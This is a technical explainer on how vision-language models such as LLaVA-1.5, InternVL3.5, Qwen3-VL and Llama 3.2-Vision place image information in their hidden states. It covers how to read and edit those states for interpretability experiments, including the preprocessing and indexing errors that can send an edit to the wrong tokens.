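# Reading and editing the hidden states of vision-language models

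## How LLaVA turns an image and a question into one sequence of vectors

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text, for example to caption photographs, read charts or answer questions about pictures. Inside the model, each small piece of the image and each piece of the question has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer revises before the model produces its next word. Researchers record these vectors to find out what information the model holds at a given point, and change them to find out what the answer depends on.

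Much of this research uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It joins two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, an open chat model. Half a year later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5. It is far weaker than the models of 2026, but its weights are public and its design is about as simple as a vision-language model's can be. The steps below follow a 336 by 336 pixel photograph and the question "What's the content of the image?" through LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with about seven billion parameters.

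### From pixels to 576 vectors

CLIP cuts the 336 × 336 pixel photograph into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which form a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder maps these to a vector of 1,024 numbers, adds a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, and sends all the patch vectors through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In these layers every patch can draw on every other, so the output vector for a patch of red paint may also contain information about the pole underneath or the street as a whole. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that it describes only the pixels in its own square.

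LLaVA uses the output of CLIP's next-to-last layer. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Liu and colleagues measured 90.92% accuracy with that layer and 89.96% with the last one. They suspect that the last layer focuses on global, abstract properties of the image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. The one-point gap is weak evidence for that explanation. CLIP also produces a class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image for classification. LLaVA drops it, leaving 576 vectors.

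These vectors are too narrow for Vicuna, whose own vectors have 4,096 numbers. A small network called the projector converts them:

p = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is one CLIP vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study that retrains LLaVA on selected data, gives the same two-layer design and the widths of 1,024 and 4,096. The projector processes each patch separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out. The original LLaVA used a single matrix. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the two-layer version, the score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.8.

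The developers trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only the projector, on images with captions. They then trained the projector and Vicuna together on questions and answers about images. The training signal came only from the words of the answer, so training rewarded the projector for making the right text more probable, not for placing its vectors near words such as "sign" or "red".

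### Replacing the placeholders

Vicuna takes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with an ID number. The processor, the code that prepares the input before the model runs, resizes the image, splits the text into tokens and marks the image's place with a special symbol, the image placeholder. In LLaVA-1.5 its ID is 32000. The source code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, contains the example question with its token IDs. The tokenizer returns 22 IDs, one of them a placeholder. The processor inserts 575 more placeholders, which brings the sequence to 597 positions. Counted from zero, they look like this:

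| Positions | Token IDs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | symbol for the start of the sequence |
| 1–3 | 3148, 1001, 29901 | marker that opens the user's turn |
| 4 | 29871 | space |
| 5–580 | 32000, 576 times | image placeholders |
| 581–582 | 29871, 13 | space, line break |
| 583–591 | 5618, 29915, 29879, 278, 2793, 310, 278, 1967, 29973 | the question, "What's the content of the image?" |
| 592 | 13 | line break |
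| 593–596 | 22933, 9047, 13566, 29901 | marker that opens the assistant's turn |

The model then looks up a learned vector, the word embedding, for each of the 21 text tokens, and replaces the placeholders with the projected CLIP vectors. The 576 positions that held placeholders are now image tokens. They follow the patch grid row by row, so the patch in row r and column c, both counted from zero, is at position 5 + 24r + c. For example, the patch in row 10, column 7 is at position 252.

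Published notation does not always match this layout. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) writes the sequence as text, image, text, which is correct here. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) writes it as image followed by text. Anyone who follows that order in the example will edit positions that are off by five.

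In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the code for LLaVA compares the number of placeholders with the number of image vectors at this step and raises an error if they differ, according to the library's *LLaVa* documentation page. Mistakes in resizing or padding can still pass this check.

### The language layers

Vicuna-7B has 32 layers. Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, so that h(i, 0) is the input: a word embedding at a text position, a projected CLIP vector at an image position. Each layer performs the same update:

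h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

a(i, l) is the output of the layer's attention step, and f(i, l) is the output of its feed-forward network. The layer adds both to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector at a position the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea in its teaching material to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer.

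The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. For every position it computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the hidden state there. It then scores how strongly position i draws on position j:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

w(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m)

Here d is the dimension of the query vectors, and the sum runs over all positions m. Position i receives the sum of the values v(j), weighted by w(i, j). Each layer has several attention heads in parallel, and a final matrix combines their results into a(i, l). The rule that sets the score to −∞ is the causal mask. Because exp(−∞) is zero, each position gives no weight to later positions. Language models have this mask because they learn to predict the next token and must not have access to it beforehand.

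In LLaVA, image tokens enter the residual stream once, at the input of the first language layer, and their information reaches other positions only through attention. No later layer receives new input from CLIP, although some other models do feed image features into deeper layers. In the example, position 596 can attend to the image tokens at positions 5–580, which is the direct path. On the text-mediated path, question tokens attend to the image first, and position 596 then attends to those question tokens.

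The image tokens end at position 580 and the question begins at 583, so the mask prevents the image tokens from attending to any word of the question at any layer. Their hidden states are the same whether the question is about the sign, the weather or the number of cars. A researcher who examines image tokens in this layout therefore learns what the model extracts from a picture in general. Any selection the model makes for a particular question must happen at position 581 or later.

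Image tokens can attend to the question only if it comes before the image. In the LLaVA-1.5 prompt format that Hugging Face documents, the image comes first. When training the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

The mask also applies among the image tokens, so the top-left patch cannot draw on any other patch, while the bottom-right patch can draw on all of them. Kim and colleagues consider this a defect because a picture has no reading order. To test whether the exchange among image tokens matters, they trained LLaVA-style models on the Qwen2.5 language models with the attention update at image positions switched off. The average score on vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9 for the three-billion-parameter model, but only from 45.0 to 40.8 for the seven-billion-parameter model. The language layers evidently continue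 to process the picture after CLIP has encoded it. It is less clear how much LLaVA-1.5 relies on this, because the models in the experiment could adapt to the missing updates during training.

### From the last hidden state to the next word

After layer 32 the model takes the hidden state at the final position, normalises its length and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that turns a hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary:

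P(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(596, 32)))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With the simplest decoding rule, the model appends the most probable token at position 597 and runs again. For a photograph with a stop sign and almost the same prompt, Hugging Face gives the answer "The image features a busy city street with a stop sign prominently displayed". Its first word, "The", would fit nearly any photograph. Experimenters therefore often write the prompt so that the next word has to express the fact they are studying. Neo and colleagues, for example, begin the model's reply with "It is a" and examine the token that follows.

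For a 32-layer model, the Transformers library returns 33 hidden states per position because it counts the input. Entry 0 is h(i, 0), the state before any layer has run, and entries 1 to 32 are the states after each layer. The code numbers layers from zero, so the module called layer 15 produces entry 16, and "layer 16" may mean different states in different papers. In the library's code for Llama-type models, which include Vicuna, entry 32 has also passed through the final normalisation, so a script that normalises it before applying the unembedding does the step twice.

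### How image vectors differ from word embeddings

Image and text tokens enter the first layer as vectors of the same width, with no label marking which is which, but their values are very different.

Projected image vectors are usually not close to any word embedding. In a LLaVA-style model on Qwen2.5-3B, Kim and colleagues compared each projected vector with every word embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Even the closest embeddings reached only about 0.1 for most patches, and they belonged to strings such as "_DM" and "_status". An image vector can still be closer to a relevant word than to other words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, trained projectors for several language models and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five nearest embeddings related to the image region. For models built on the language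 model OLMo, 34–62% of image tokens passed from the input layer on; for those built on Qwen2, fewer than 20% did. *BASIC* (2025) describes an experiment on LLaVA-1.5 itself that replaced every image vector with its closest word embedding and then asked the model for a description. The descriptions were poorer but still fitted the pictures, at least in the examples given.

Image vectors are also much longer than word embeddings. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured an average norm of 39.96 for LLaVA-1.5's image vectors after the projector, 37 times the average of 1.08 for its word embeddings. The standard deviation for image vectors, 45.58, exceeds their average, so a minority must be far longer than average. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found image norms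 between about 10 and 1,000 on 5,000 photographs, and text norms between roughly 0.3 and 1. Part of the gap arises in training. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that the norms rose significantly while a mapping network for Vicuna was learning. The size of the gap varies across models. Li and colleagues measured average norms of 56.88 for image vectors and 0.86 for word embeddings in Qwen-2.5-VL, but 4.58 and 0.80 in GLM-4.1V.

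The difference persists because of how the layers work. Before each attention or feed-forward step Vicuna normalises a copy of the hidden state, and it adds the result of the step to the unnormalised original. The size of the update therefore does not grow with the length of the vector that receives it. Li and colleagues derive the angle θ by which an update turns a hidden state h:

tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

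C is the length of the update, and φ is the angle between the update and h. A hypothetical update of length 5 at a right angle to h would turn an image vector of norm 40 by 7 degrees and a word embedding of norm 1.08 by 78 degrees. The derivation assumes that C and φ are the same for all tokens in a layer, which will not hold exactly in real layers. Still, in every model Li and colleagues measured, image tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens did.

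Qi and colleagues propose a different effect, in which long image vectors inflate the attention scores and obscure information about position. This is hard to reconcile with Vicuna, which computes its queries and keys from the normalised copy of each vector.

The length of these vectors matters when editing them. A vector of zeros or a word embedding at an image position may be unlike any input the layers received there in training. Neo and colleagues therefore ablate image tokens by replacing them with an average image vector, although averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than a typical one.

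### Reading a hidden state and editing one

Reading a hidden state means recording it during a normal run and analysing it, for example by applying the unembedding to see which words score highest, or by training a small classifier to predict a fact from it. Editing a hidden state means replacing h(i, l), the vector at position i after layer l, with another vector, running layers l+1 to 32 on the changed sequence, and comparing the output with that of the normal run.

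Reading a hidden state can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, Kim and colleagues applied the unembedding to LLaVA's image tokens after the last layer and found fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat. These states cannot affect the answer, because the next word depends only on the hidden state at the final position, and no further layer remains to pass information there from other positions. Replacing all 576 of them with noise would not change the answer. Earlier states that give the same words might affect the answer a great deal. Only editing them can show whether they do, because the two runs are otherwise identical and any difference in the answer must come from the replaced vector.

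Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled the 576 projected vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B before the first language layer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, by 0.85 on the general question set VQAv2, and by 2.74 on GQA, whose questions more often concern relations between objects. The order of the image tokens therefore makes little difference to the answers on these benchmarks. The model may still use information about where things are, because CLIP adds each patch's position in the grid before the shuffle, and the shuffled vectors may still contain it. Qi and colleagues also suspect that common benchmarks barely test for spatial detail.

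## Where image information enters other models

In LLaVA, overwriting the 576 image vectors at the input of the first language layer replaces everything the language model receives from the image. The same edit works on InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL if it is made at the right positions. In Qwen3-VL, it leaves some of the original image's information, and Llama 3.2-Vision has no image positions to overwrite.

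### Merged patches

InternVL3.5, an open model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL insert projected image vectors into the sequence as LLaVA does, but merge neighbouring patches so that the image takes up fewer positions. InternVL3.5's encoder turns a 448 × 448 pixel tile into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch vectors. An operation called pixel shuffle joins each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one longer vector, and the projector maps it to the language model's width, leaving 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-layer network, the merger, to turn each 2 × 2 block into one token.

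The area that one image token covers depends on the patch size. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this area as 28 × 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and 32 × 32 in Qwen3-VL, which also merges 2 × 2 patches. A 448 × 448 image therefore becomes 256 tokens in the first two models and 196 in Qwen3-VL.

After the merger, the four patches no longer have separate vectors. To remove something that fills a single patch, an experimenter must either remove the three neighbouring patches too or edit the encoder's output before the merger.

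Small objects may cover only a handful of tokens. Ge and colleagues shrank photographs from V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, to about a seventeenth of their pixels, so that the region holding the answer typically covered four of Qwen2.5-VL's roughly 250 image tokens. They also tested milder settings that kept about a quarter or a third of the pixels. They examined questions that a model answered incorrectly from a shrunken picture but correctly once it received a full-resolution crop. With these settings combined, on V\* and a similar benchmark, enlarging the region's shrunken pixels to fill more tokens corrected 65–74% of these errors, depending on the model. Enlarging a random region corrected 1–2%, and inserting the region's old tokens a second time corrected 4–9%. The shrunken picture often contained the detail, but the few tokens did not represent it in a form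 the model could use. An edit to such tokens may have no effect for the same reason.

The hidden states of image tokens over an object also depend on what surrounds it. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, compared these states when the object was in its full scene and when it was on a grey background. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.68 in InternVL3.5-14B.

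A token's index depends on the order in which the model lists its image tokens. Both Qwen models follow the merged grid row by row, so the token in row r and column c has index r · W + c within the image, where W is the number of columns. InternVL lists all 256 tokens of one tile before starting the next. In a picture of 2 × 2 tiles, which makes a grid of 32 × 32 tokens, the token in row 3, column 20 lies in the second tile at row 3, column 4, so its index is 256 + 3 · 16 + 4 = 308. Qwen's formula would give 116, which in InternVL is the token in row 7, column 4 of the first tile, so the edit would change the wrong part of the picture without raising an error.

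When InternVL uses more than one tile, it also appends a thumbnail of the whole picture, so an object that an experimenter has removed from its tile may still be visible in the thumbnail's tokens. SmolVLM, a small open model, places row markers among the image tokens, so the image tokens do not form an unbroken block. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that handles such differences for four model families.

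### DeepStack: image features in later layers

Qwen3-VL places merged image tokens in the sequence and then adds more image features to them inside the language model. The idea comes from *DeepStack* (2024) by Meng, Yang and colleagues, whose model adds vectors from a higher-resolution view of the picture to the outputs of its first four language layers. This supplies more detail without lengthening the sequence. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that instead takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder, passes each set through its own merger, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language layers.

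*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives the encoder layers, counted from zero, as 5, 11 and 17 in the models with two and four billion parameters, and 8, 16 and 24 in the larger ones. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a study of image and text retrieval, lists 5, 11 and 17 as layers of the language model, so an experimenter who relied on it would look in the wrong part of the model.

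With these additions, the update at an image position becomes

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l) + v(i, l)

where v(i, l) is the added image feature for l = 1, 2 and 3, and zero in all later layers. At text positions it is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on photo A, which shows a red bus, and overwrites the input vectors at all image positions with those from photo B, where the bus is blue. The photos have the same size and the prompts are identical. Layer 1 then computes at each image position exactly what it would compute for photo B. But the encoder ran on photo A, so the program adds photo A's features to the result:

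h′(i, 1) = h_B(i, 1) − v_B(i, 1) + v_A(i, 1)

Layer 2 processes this mixture, and the program adds features of photo A twice more. From layer 2 on, when question tokens attend to the image, they attend to a blend of two photos.

There are two ways to avoid the blend. One is to replace the three added sets of features along with the input. Ge and colleagues did this when they reused image tokens, storing all three sets and inserting them for the same positions as the main tokens. The other is to overwrite the image positions after the third addition, at h(i, 3). The model adds no features of photo A after that, but by then the question tokens have attended to photo A in three layers, and their hidden states retain information from it.

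The result also depends on where the hook, the function that records or changes a layer's vectors during a run, is attached. In vLLM's code for Qwen3-VL, the image features are added outside the layer, after it returns its output. A hook on the third layer's output therefore records the state before v(i, 3) is added, and a vector written there still has photo A's features added to it. A hook on the fourth layer's input avoids this. *modeling qwen3 vl*, a modified copy of the Transformers code, uses the same order but writes the sum into the layer's own output tensor. A hook that stores a reference to that tensor therefore ends up with the state after the addition, and copying the tensor in the hook preserves the state before it.

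Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL* documentation warns that the language model is "not a pure text-only model" and lists the added features as a separate, optional argument. If a script stores the input vectors and later passes only those to the language model, the model runs without the added features.

#### How much the later features matter

Du and colleagues tested which image features determine the answer when those supplied at the input conflict with those added later. In each of 64 photographs, they recoloured two objects, one at a time, from red to blue, which gave 128 edits. They supplied the recoloured version either only at the input or only through the later additions, then asked for the object's colour. Editing the input changed 81 of 124 answers to blue in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93 of 126 in the 32-billion-parameter version, while editing the later additions changed none in either model. In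 the original DeepStack model, editing the later additions changed 80 of 128 answers and editing the input changed 6, so two models with the same basic design can depend on different entry points.

Deletion experiments show that the later additions of image features matter, although the Qwen colour results alone might suggest ignoring them. On GQA questions about attributes such as colour, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.75% with all image features intact, 67.60% when Du and colleagues set the input vectors to zero but left the later additions alone, and 43.20% when they set both to zero. Someone who deleted only the input vectors would wrongly conclude that the 32B model hardly needs the picture. The 8B version scored 72.50%, 54.45% and 31.55% under the same three conditions.

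The later additions can also gain influence when the input is blurred. Du and colleagues gave the 32B model striped shapes and supplied the wrong stripe direction through the later additions. This changed 20% of answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without the conflicting features, the model answered every question correctly at that level of blur, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. In the 8B model, however, the later additions had less influence on stripe scores with the strongest blur than with a sharp input.

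Image features that enter at later layers can affect the results of experiments that corrupt the image only at the input. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added strong noise to the image tokens at layer 0 in five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy fell to about chance. Strong noise therefore seems able to drown out image information that arrives later, but milder corruption may not. In a counting experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, Neo, Zheng and colleagues set selected image tokens to zero at the input. Unless their code also removed the DeepStack features, those positions received image information again after the first layer.

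In other models the additions continue to later layers. Image information enters Granite Vision 4.1, from IBM, at seven later points, the last at layer 21. Du and colleagues also found that the effect of deleting features depends on what replaces them. Accuracy on the GQA questions was 11.66% when Granite's input features were set to zero and 69.77% when they were set to their average over 48 other images.

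### Cross-attention: image vectors outside the sequence

Flamingo, which DeepMind presented in 2022, keeps images out of the text sequence. A small network condenses each image into 64 vectors, and text positions attend to these vectors through cross-attention layers added between the layers of an existing language model. Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision works similarly. In its 11-billion-parameter version, 8 of the 40 language layers are cross-attention layers (3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from zero).

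In a cross-attention layer the query comes from a text position i, and the keys and values come from the image vectors z(j):

c(i, l) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · v(z(j))

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + g₁ · c(i, l) + g₂ · f(i, l)

The weights w(i, j) sum to 1 over the image vectors, so patches and words do not compete for attention in these layers, unlike in LLaVA. The gates g₁ and g₂ are learned numbers that scale what the layer adds to the text stream.

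The language layers never update z(j), so an image patch has no hidden state "after layer 15" that a researcher could decode into words or copy into another run. The equivalent experiments have to use the text positions, which carry image information from layer 3 on. Self-attention layers can then pass this information from one text position to another, so both the direct and the text-mediated path exist here too.

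An experimenter can swap the whole image by replacing the vectors z(j) once, before the language model runs, and all eight layers then use the new ones. The experimenter can test what a single layer contributes by replacing or removing c(i, l) in that layer only. Setting c(i, l) to zero blocks all image information at that layer but keeps what the text positions collected in earlier layers.

In *modeling_moss_vl.py*, the code of another model with cross-attention, the program can store the keys and values of the cross-attention layers and reuse them for each new word it generates. Changing z(j) after they are stored does not affect the answer.

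Standard tools often assume that the image occupies positions in the sequence. *Spectra* does not yet support cross-attention models, and Neo, Zheng and colleagues suggest separate hook names for these models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues had to write a separate interface for Llama 3.2-Vision.

### Images as vocabulary entries

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, represents images as discrete tokens instead of using a projector. A separate network, the image tokenizer, turns a 512 × 512 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list of 8,192. That entry's number becomes a token ID in the same vocabulary as the words, and the model looks up its embedding as it does for a word. The picture therefore takes up 1,024 positions.

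When images enter a model as token IDs, replacing one ID with another is a cleaner edit than inserting a vector of zeros or an average of several embeddings. The new ID always gives the layers an input vector they received in training, although it may not fit its neighbours. Zeros and averages are not in the embedding table, so they lack this guarantee.

Chameleon also differs from LLaVA in its training. It learns to predict the next token whether that token is a word or an image symbol, so the hidden state at an image position has to support a prediction about the next piece of the image. LLaVA is not trained to make this prediction. Applying the unembedding to Chameleon's image tokens may therefore give image symbols higher scores than words, even if the hidden state contains information about the object. The deletion experiments show that the symbol marking the end of the image has a special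 role in models of this kind.

### Which positions can attend to which

LLaVA's causal mask keeps image tokens from attending to a question that follows them. The Transformers-based code for Qwen3-VL builds the same kind of mask over the entire sequence. In Google's PaliGemma (2024), however, the prompt is the image followed by the question, and every prompt position can attend to every other, so image tokens can attend to the question. The causal mask applies only to the answer tokens.

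The top-left patch in PaliGemma can consequently draw on the bottom-right one, and image tokens can draw on the question from the first layer. This changes three things for an experimenter:

- The hidden states of the image tokens differ from question to question, so a recording made with one question does not describe the image tokens under another.
- Copying an image token from a run with a different question also copies some information about that question. Both runs need the same wording if the picture is to be the only difference.
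- Editing one image token can change all the others, including those before it. In a causal model, positions before the edit remain exactly as they were, which provides a simple check that the edit went to the right place. In PaliGemma this check does not work.

Attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from attending to others, needs more care for the same reason. If question tokens are blocked from attending to image tokens, the image tokens can still collect information from the question, and the final position can read the result from them.

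Some recent models have layers without the attention weights that a knockout acts on. *ReLoop-UME* reports that 18 of the 24 language layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention. These layers keep a running summary of earlier positions instead of computing a separate weight for each pair, so there is no s(i, j) to set to −∞, and the standard method applies only to the other six layers.

### Position numbers

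Attention also needs information about token order. Vicuna and the Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position number. The score s(i, j) then depends on the distance between the two tokens' position numbers. LLaVA numbers all tokens consecutively, so vertically adjacent image patches are 24 positions apart.

Since Qwen2-VL, the Qwen models have given each token three position numbers, for time, row and column. Each text token has the same number on all three axes. Suppose four text tokens, numbered 0 to 3, come before an image of 14 × 14 tokens. In the code for Qwen3-VL, the image token in row r and column c gets the numbers (4, 4 + r, 4 + c). The next text token gets 18 on every axis, one more than the highest number in the image, although it is token 200 in the sequence, counting from 0.

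The question can therefore start at different position numbers after two images with the same number of tokens. A 7 × 28 grid also has 196 tokens, but the text after it starts at position 32. An experimenter who copies hidden states between two runs should match the grid shape as well as the token count.

The rotation affects only queries and keys and never becomes part of the hidden state. If an experimenter copies a hidden state from row 2 to row 9, the next layer treats it as a token in row 9. Any information about row 2 that the encoder or an earlier layer wrote into the vector moves with it and may conflict with the new position.

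Qwen3-VL also changed how the three numbers enter the queries and keys. Earlier Qwen versions reserved one block of dimensions for each axis, which gave the axes unequal ranges of rotation speeds and hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL interleaves the axes' dimensions to avoid this. As a result, an edit to one block of dimensions that alters only row information in Qwen2.5-VL would alter all three axes in Qwen3-VL.

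How much the position numbers matter depends on the task. Ge and colleagues kept only the image tokens from the region that held the answer. They either left the tokens' original position numbers in place or renumbered them as if the region were a complete small image. Both versions corrected almost the same share of errors. Keeping the original numbers corrected 14% in Qwen2.5-VL, 21% in Qwen3-VL and 27% in InternVL3, while renumbering corrected 13%, 21% and 25%. Because only one region was left, the experiment could not test how the models relate distant parts of an image.

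### Entry points compared

| Model | Where the image enters | Image tokens or vectors | Where to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | input | 576 | input vectors |
| InternVL3.5 | input | 256 per tile, plus a 256-token thumbnail if there are several tiles | input vectors, in tile order |
| Qwen2.5-VL | input | 1 per 28 × 28 pixels | input vectors |
| Qwen3-VL | input and after layers 1–3 | 1 per 32 × 32 pixels | input vectors and the three added sets, or the input of layer 4 |
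| Granite Vision 4.1 | input and seven later entries | 144 per 24 × 24 patches | input vectors and the seven added sets |
| PaliGemma, 224-pixel version | input | 256 | input vectors, with the same question in both runs |
| Flamingo | cross-attention layers | 64, outside the sequence | image vectors, or the output of one cross-attention layer |
| Llama 3.2-Vision 11B | eight cross-attention layers | 1,601 per tile, up to four tiles, outside the sequence | image vectors, or the output of one cross-attention layer |
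| Chameleon | input, as token IDs | 1,024 | token IDs |

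## Preprocessing errors that invalidate an experiment, and how to catch them

To edit the image token over a stop sign, an experimenter must first find its position in the sequence, which depends on how the processor resized the picture, how many placeholders it inserted and how much text comes before them. A mistake here often raises no error. The model answers as usual, and the experimenter attributes the result to a part of the picture that the edit never touched. Neo and colleagues, who built the Spectra library, warn that an off-by-one index "can silently invalidate an entire experiment".

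### Cropping or padding

LLaVA-1.5's image encoder accepts only 336 × 336 pixel images, and most photographs are not square. A centre crop shrinks the picture until its shorter side measures 336 pixels, then cuts off both ends of the longer side. Padding adds plain bars until the picture is square, then shrinks it.

Hugging Face tells users to set `do_pad=True` in the LLaVA image processor to match the logits, the raw word scores, of the original implementation. Vilas and colleagues, who ran Hugging Face's version of LLaVA-1.5-13B, write that the inputs are padded to a square and then resized, while Neo and colleagues use the phrase "crop-and-resize" for a group of models that includes LLaVA-1.5. Both may be right about the code they ran, because this step depends on a setting. Anyone who repeats such an experiment has to check that setting, since the model's name does not determine it.

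Both methods scale the picture and shift it, so the same formula gives the new place of a pixel (x, y):

x′ = s · x + a

y′ = s · y + b

For an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, centre cropping gives s = 336/480 = 0.7, a = −56 and b = 0. Padding gives s = 336/640 = 0.525, a = 0 and b = 42.

Cropping moves the point (110, 110), measured from the top-left corner, to (21, 77). Patches are 14 pixels wide, so, counting from zero, the point falls in row 5, column 1, which is image token 24 · 5 + 1 = 121. Padding moves the same point to (57.75, 99.75), in row 7, column 4, which is token 24 · 7 + 4 = 172. In the example prompt from the first section, five text tokens come before the image, so the point's token is at position 126 of the sequence with cropping and 177 with padding.

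If the script is written for a cropped image but the processor pads the image instead, the script edits token 121. In the padded image, that token covers the original pixels from about 27 to 53 across and 53 to 80 down, which doesn't include the point (110, 110).

The crop discards 80 pixels on the left and 80 on the right, a quarter of the picture, so an object there is missing from all 576 tokens. Padding keeps the whole picture, but the bars fill three rows of patches at the top and three at the bottom, so 144 of the 576 tokens start out blank. Some experimenters use an average over all image tokens as a neutral replacement, and with padding that average includes the 144 blank ones. With padding, each patch also covers more of the original, about 27 × 27 pixels instead of 20 × 20.

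### The same point in other models

InternVL3.5's processor doesn't crop or pad the picture but stretches it to fill a grid of 448-pixel tiles, which can distort its proportions. With a single tile, the 640 × 480 picture shrinks to 0.7 of its width and 0.93 of its height, so each axis needs its own scale factor.

The Qwen processors round each side to a multiple of the token size, 28 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL and 32 for Qwen3-VL, and keep the total number of pixels within set limits. Qwen2.5-VL resizes the example picture from 640 × 480 to 644 × 476 pixels, which gives 23 columns and 17 rows of tokens. Qwen3-VL leaves the picture at its original size because both sides are already multiples of 32, which gives 20 columns and 15 rows.

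| Model and preprocessing | Size after processing | Row, column | Image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, centre crop | 336 × 336 | 5, 1 | 121 |
| LLaVA-1.5, padding | 336 × 336 | 7, 4 | 172 |
| InternVL3.5, one tile | 448 × 448 | 3, 2 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 644 × 476 | 3, 3 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL | 640 × 480 | 3, 3 | 63 |

A script can easily get the number of columns wrong. If it divides the original width by 28 and drops the remainder, it gets 22 columns for Qwen2.5-VL instead of 23. Its token index is then correct in the top row, one too low in the next row, and ten too low in row 10, so a test on an object near the top edge would hardly show the error. The processor returns the true grid in `image_grid_thw`, which counts patches before merging, so the height and width have to be halved to get the number of tokens.

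### From an object to a set of tokens

An object rarely lines up with the token grid, and researchers differ in how they handle the patches along its edge. Vilas and colleagues projected each object's outline onto the grid and kept only the patches that lay entirely inside it. This suits an experiment that reads hidden states, because no chosen patch shows background. In a deletion experiment, the same rule would miss the parts of the object in the patches along its edge.

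In their study of zooming, Ge and colleagues enlarged the box around the target by half the length of its longer side, then extended it outward to whole tokens, with a minimum of 2 × 2. This captures the whole object along with some background, so they repeated every operation on a random region of the same size to measure how much of an effect came from the operation itself rather than the target.

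### Small differences in pixel values

Some experiments need the picture exactly as the model received it, for instance to blur one object in the shrunken version. Calling an image library's resize function directly does not guarantee this. Ge and colleagues found that a direct bicubic resize, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels, differed from the Qwen processor's output by up to three grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They reproduced the pixel values exactly by calling the processor's own resize on the 8-bit image.

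They also compared a crop from the already shrunken picture with one cut from the original photograph and reduced to the same size. In a sample of 40 pictures, the two crops differed by 1.2 grey levels on average. When added to the prompt, they corrected almost the same share of the model's errors, but in 2–4% of cases only one of them corrected the error. Such differences would barely change an average over hundreds of pictures, but they could change a conclusion from a single picture, and a comparison that expects identical hidden states would fail.

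### From the image token to a position in the sequence

An image token's position in the sequence depends on its index within the image and on whether the processor puts other tokens before the image or partway through it.

Older versions of the Transformers library put a single image placeholder in the list of token IDs, and the model later replaced it with 576 vectors. According to Hugging Face, versions after 4.46 issue a warning if the processor lacks the settings it needs to insert all the placeholders itself. With a single placeholder, the example prompt has 22 token IDs but 597 hidden states. The question's first word, "What", is at position 8 in the token IDs and position 583 in the hidden states. A script that finds the word in the token IDs and edits the hidden state at the same position changes image token 3, in the top row of the picture, instead of the word.

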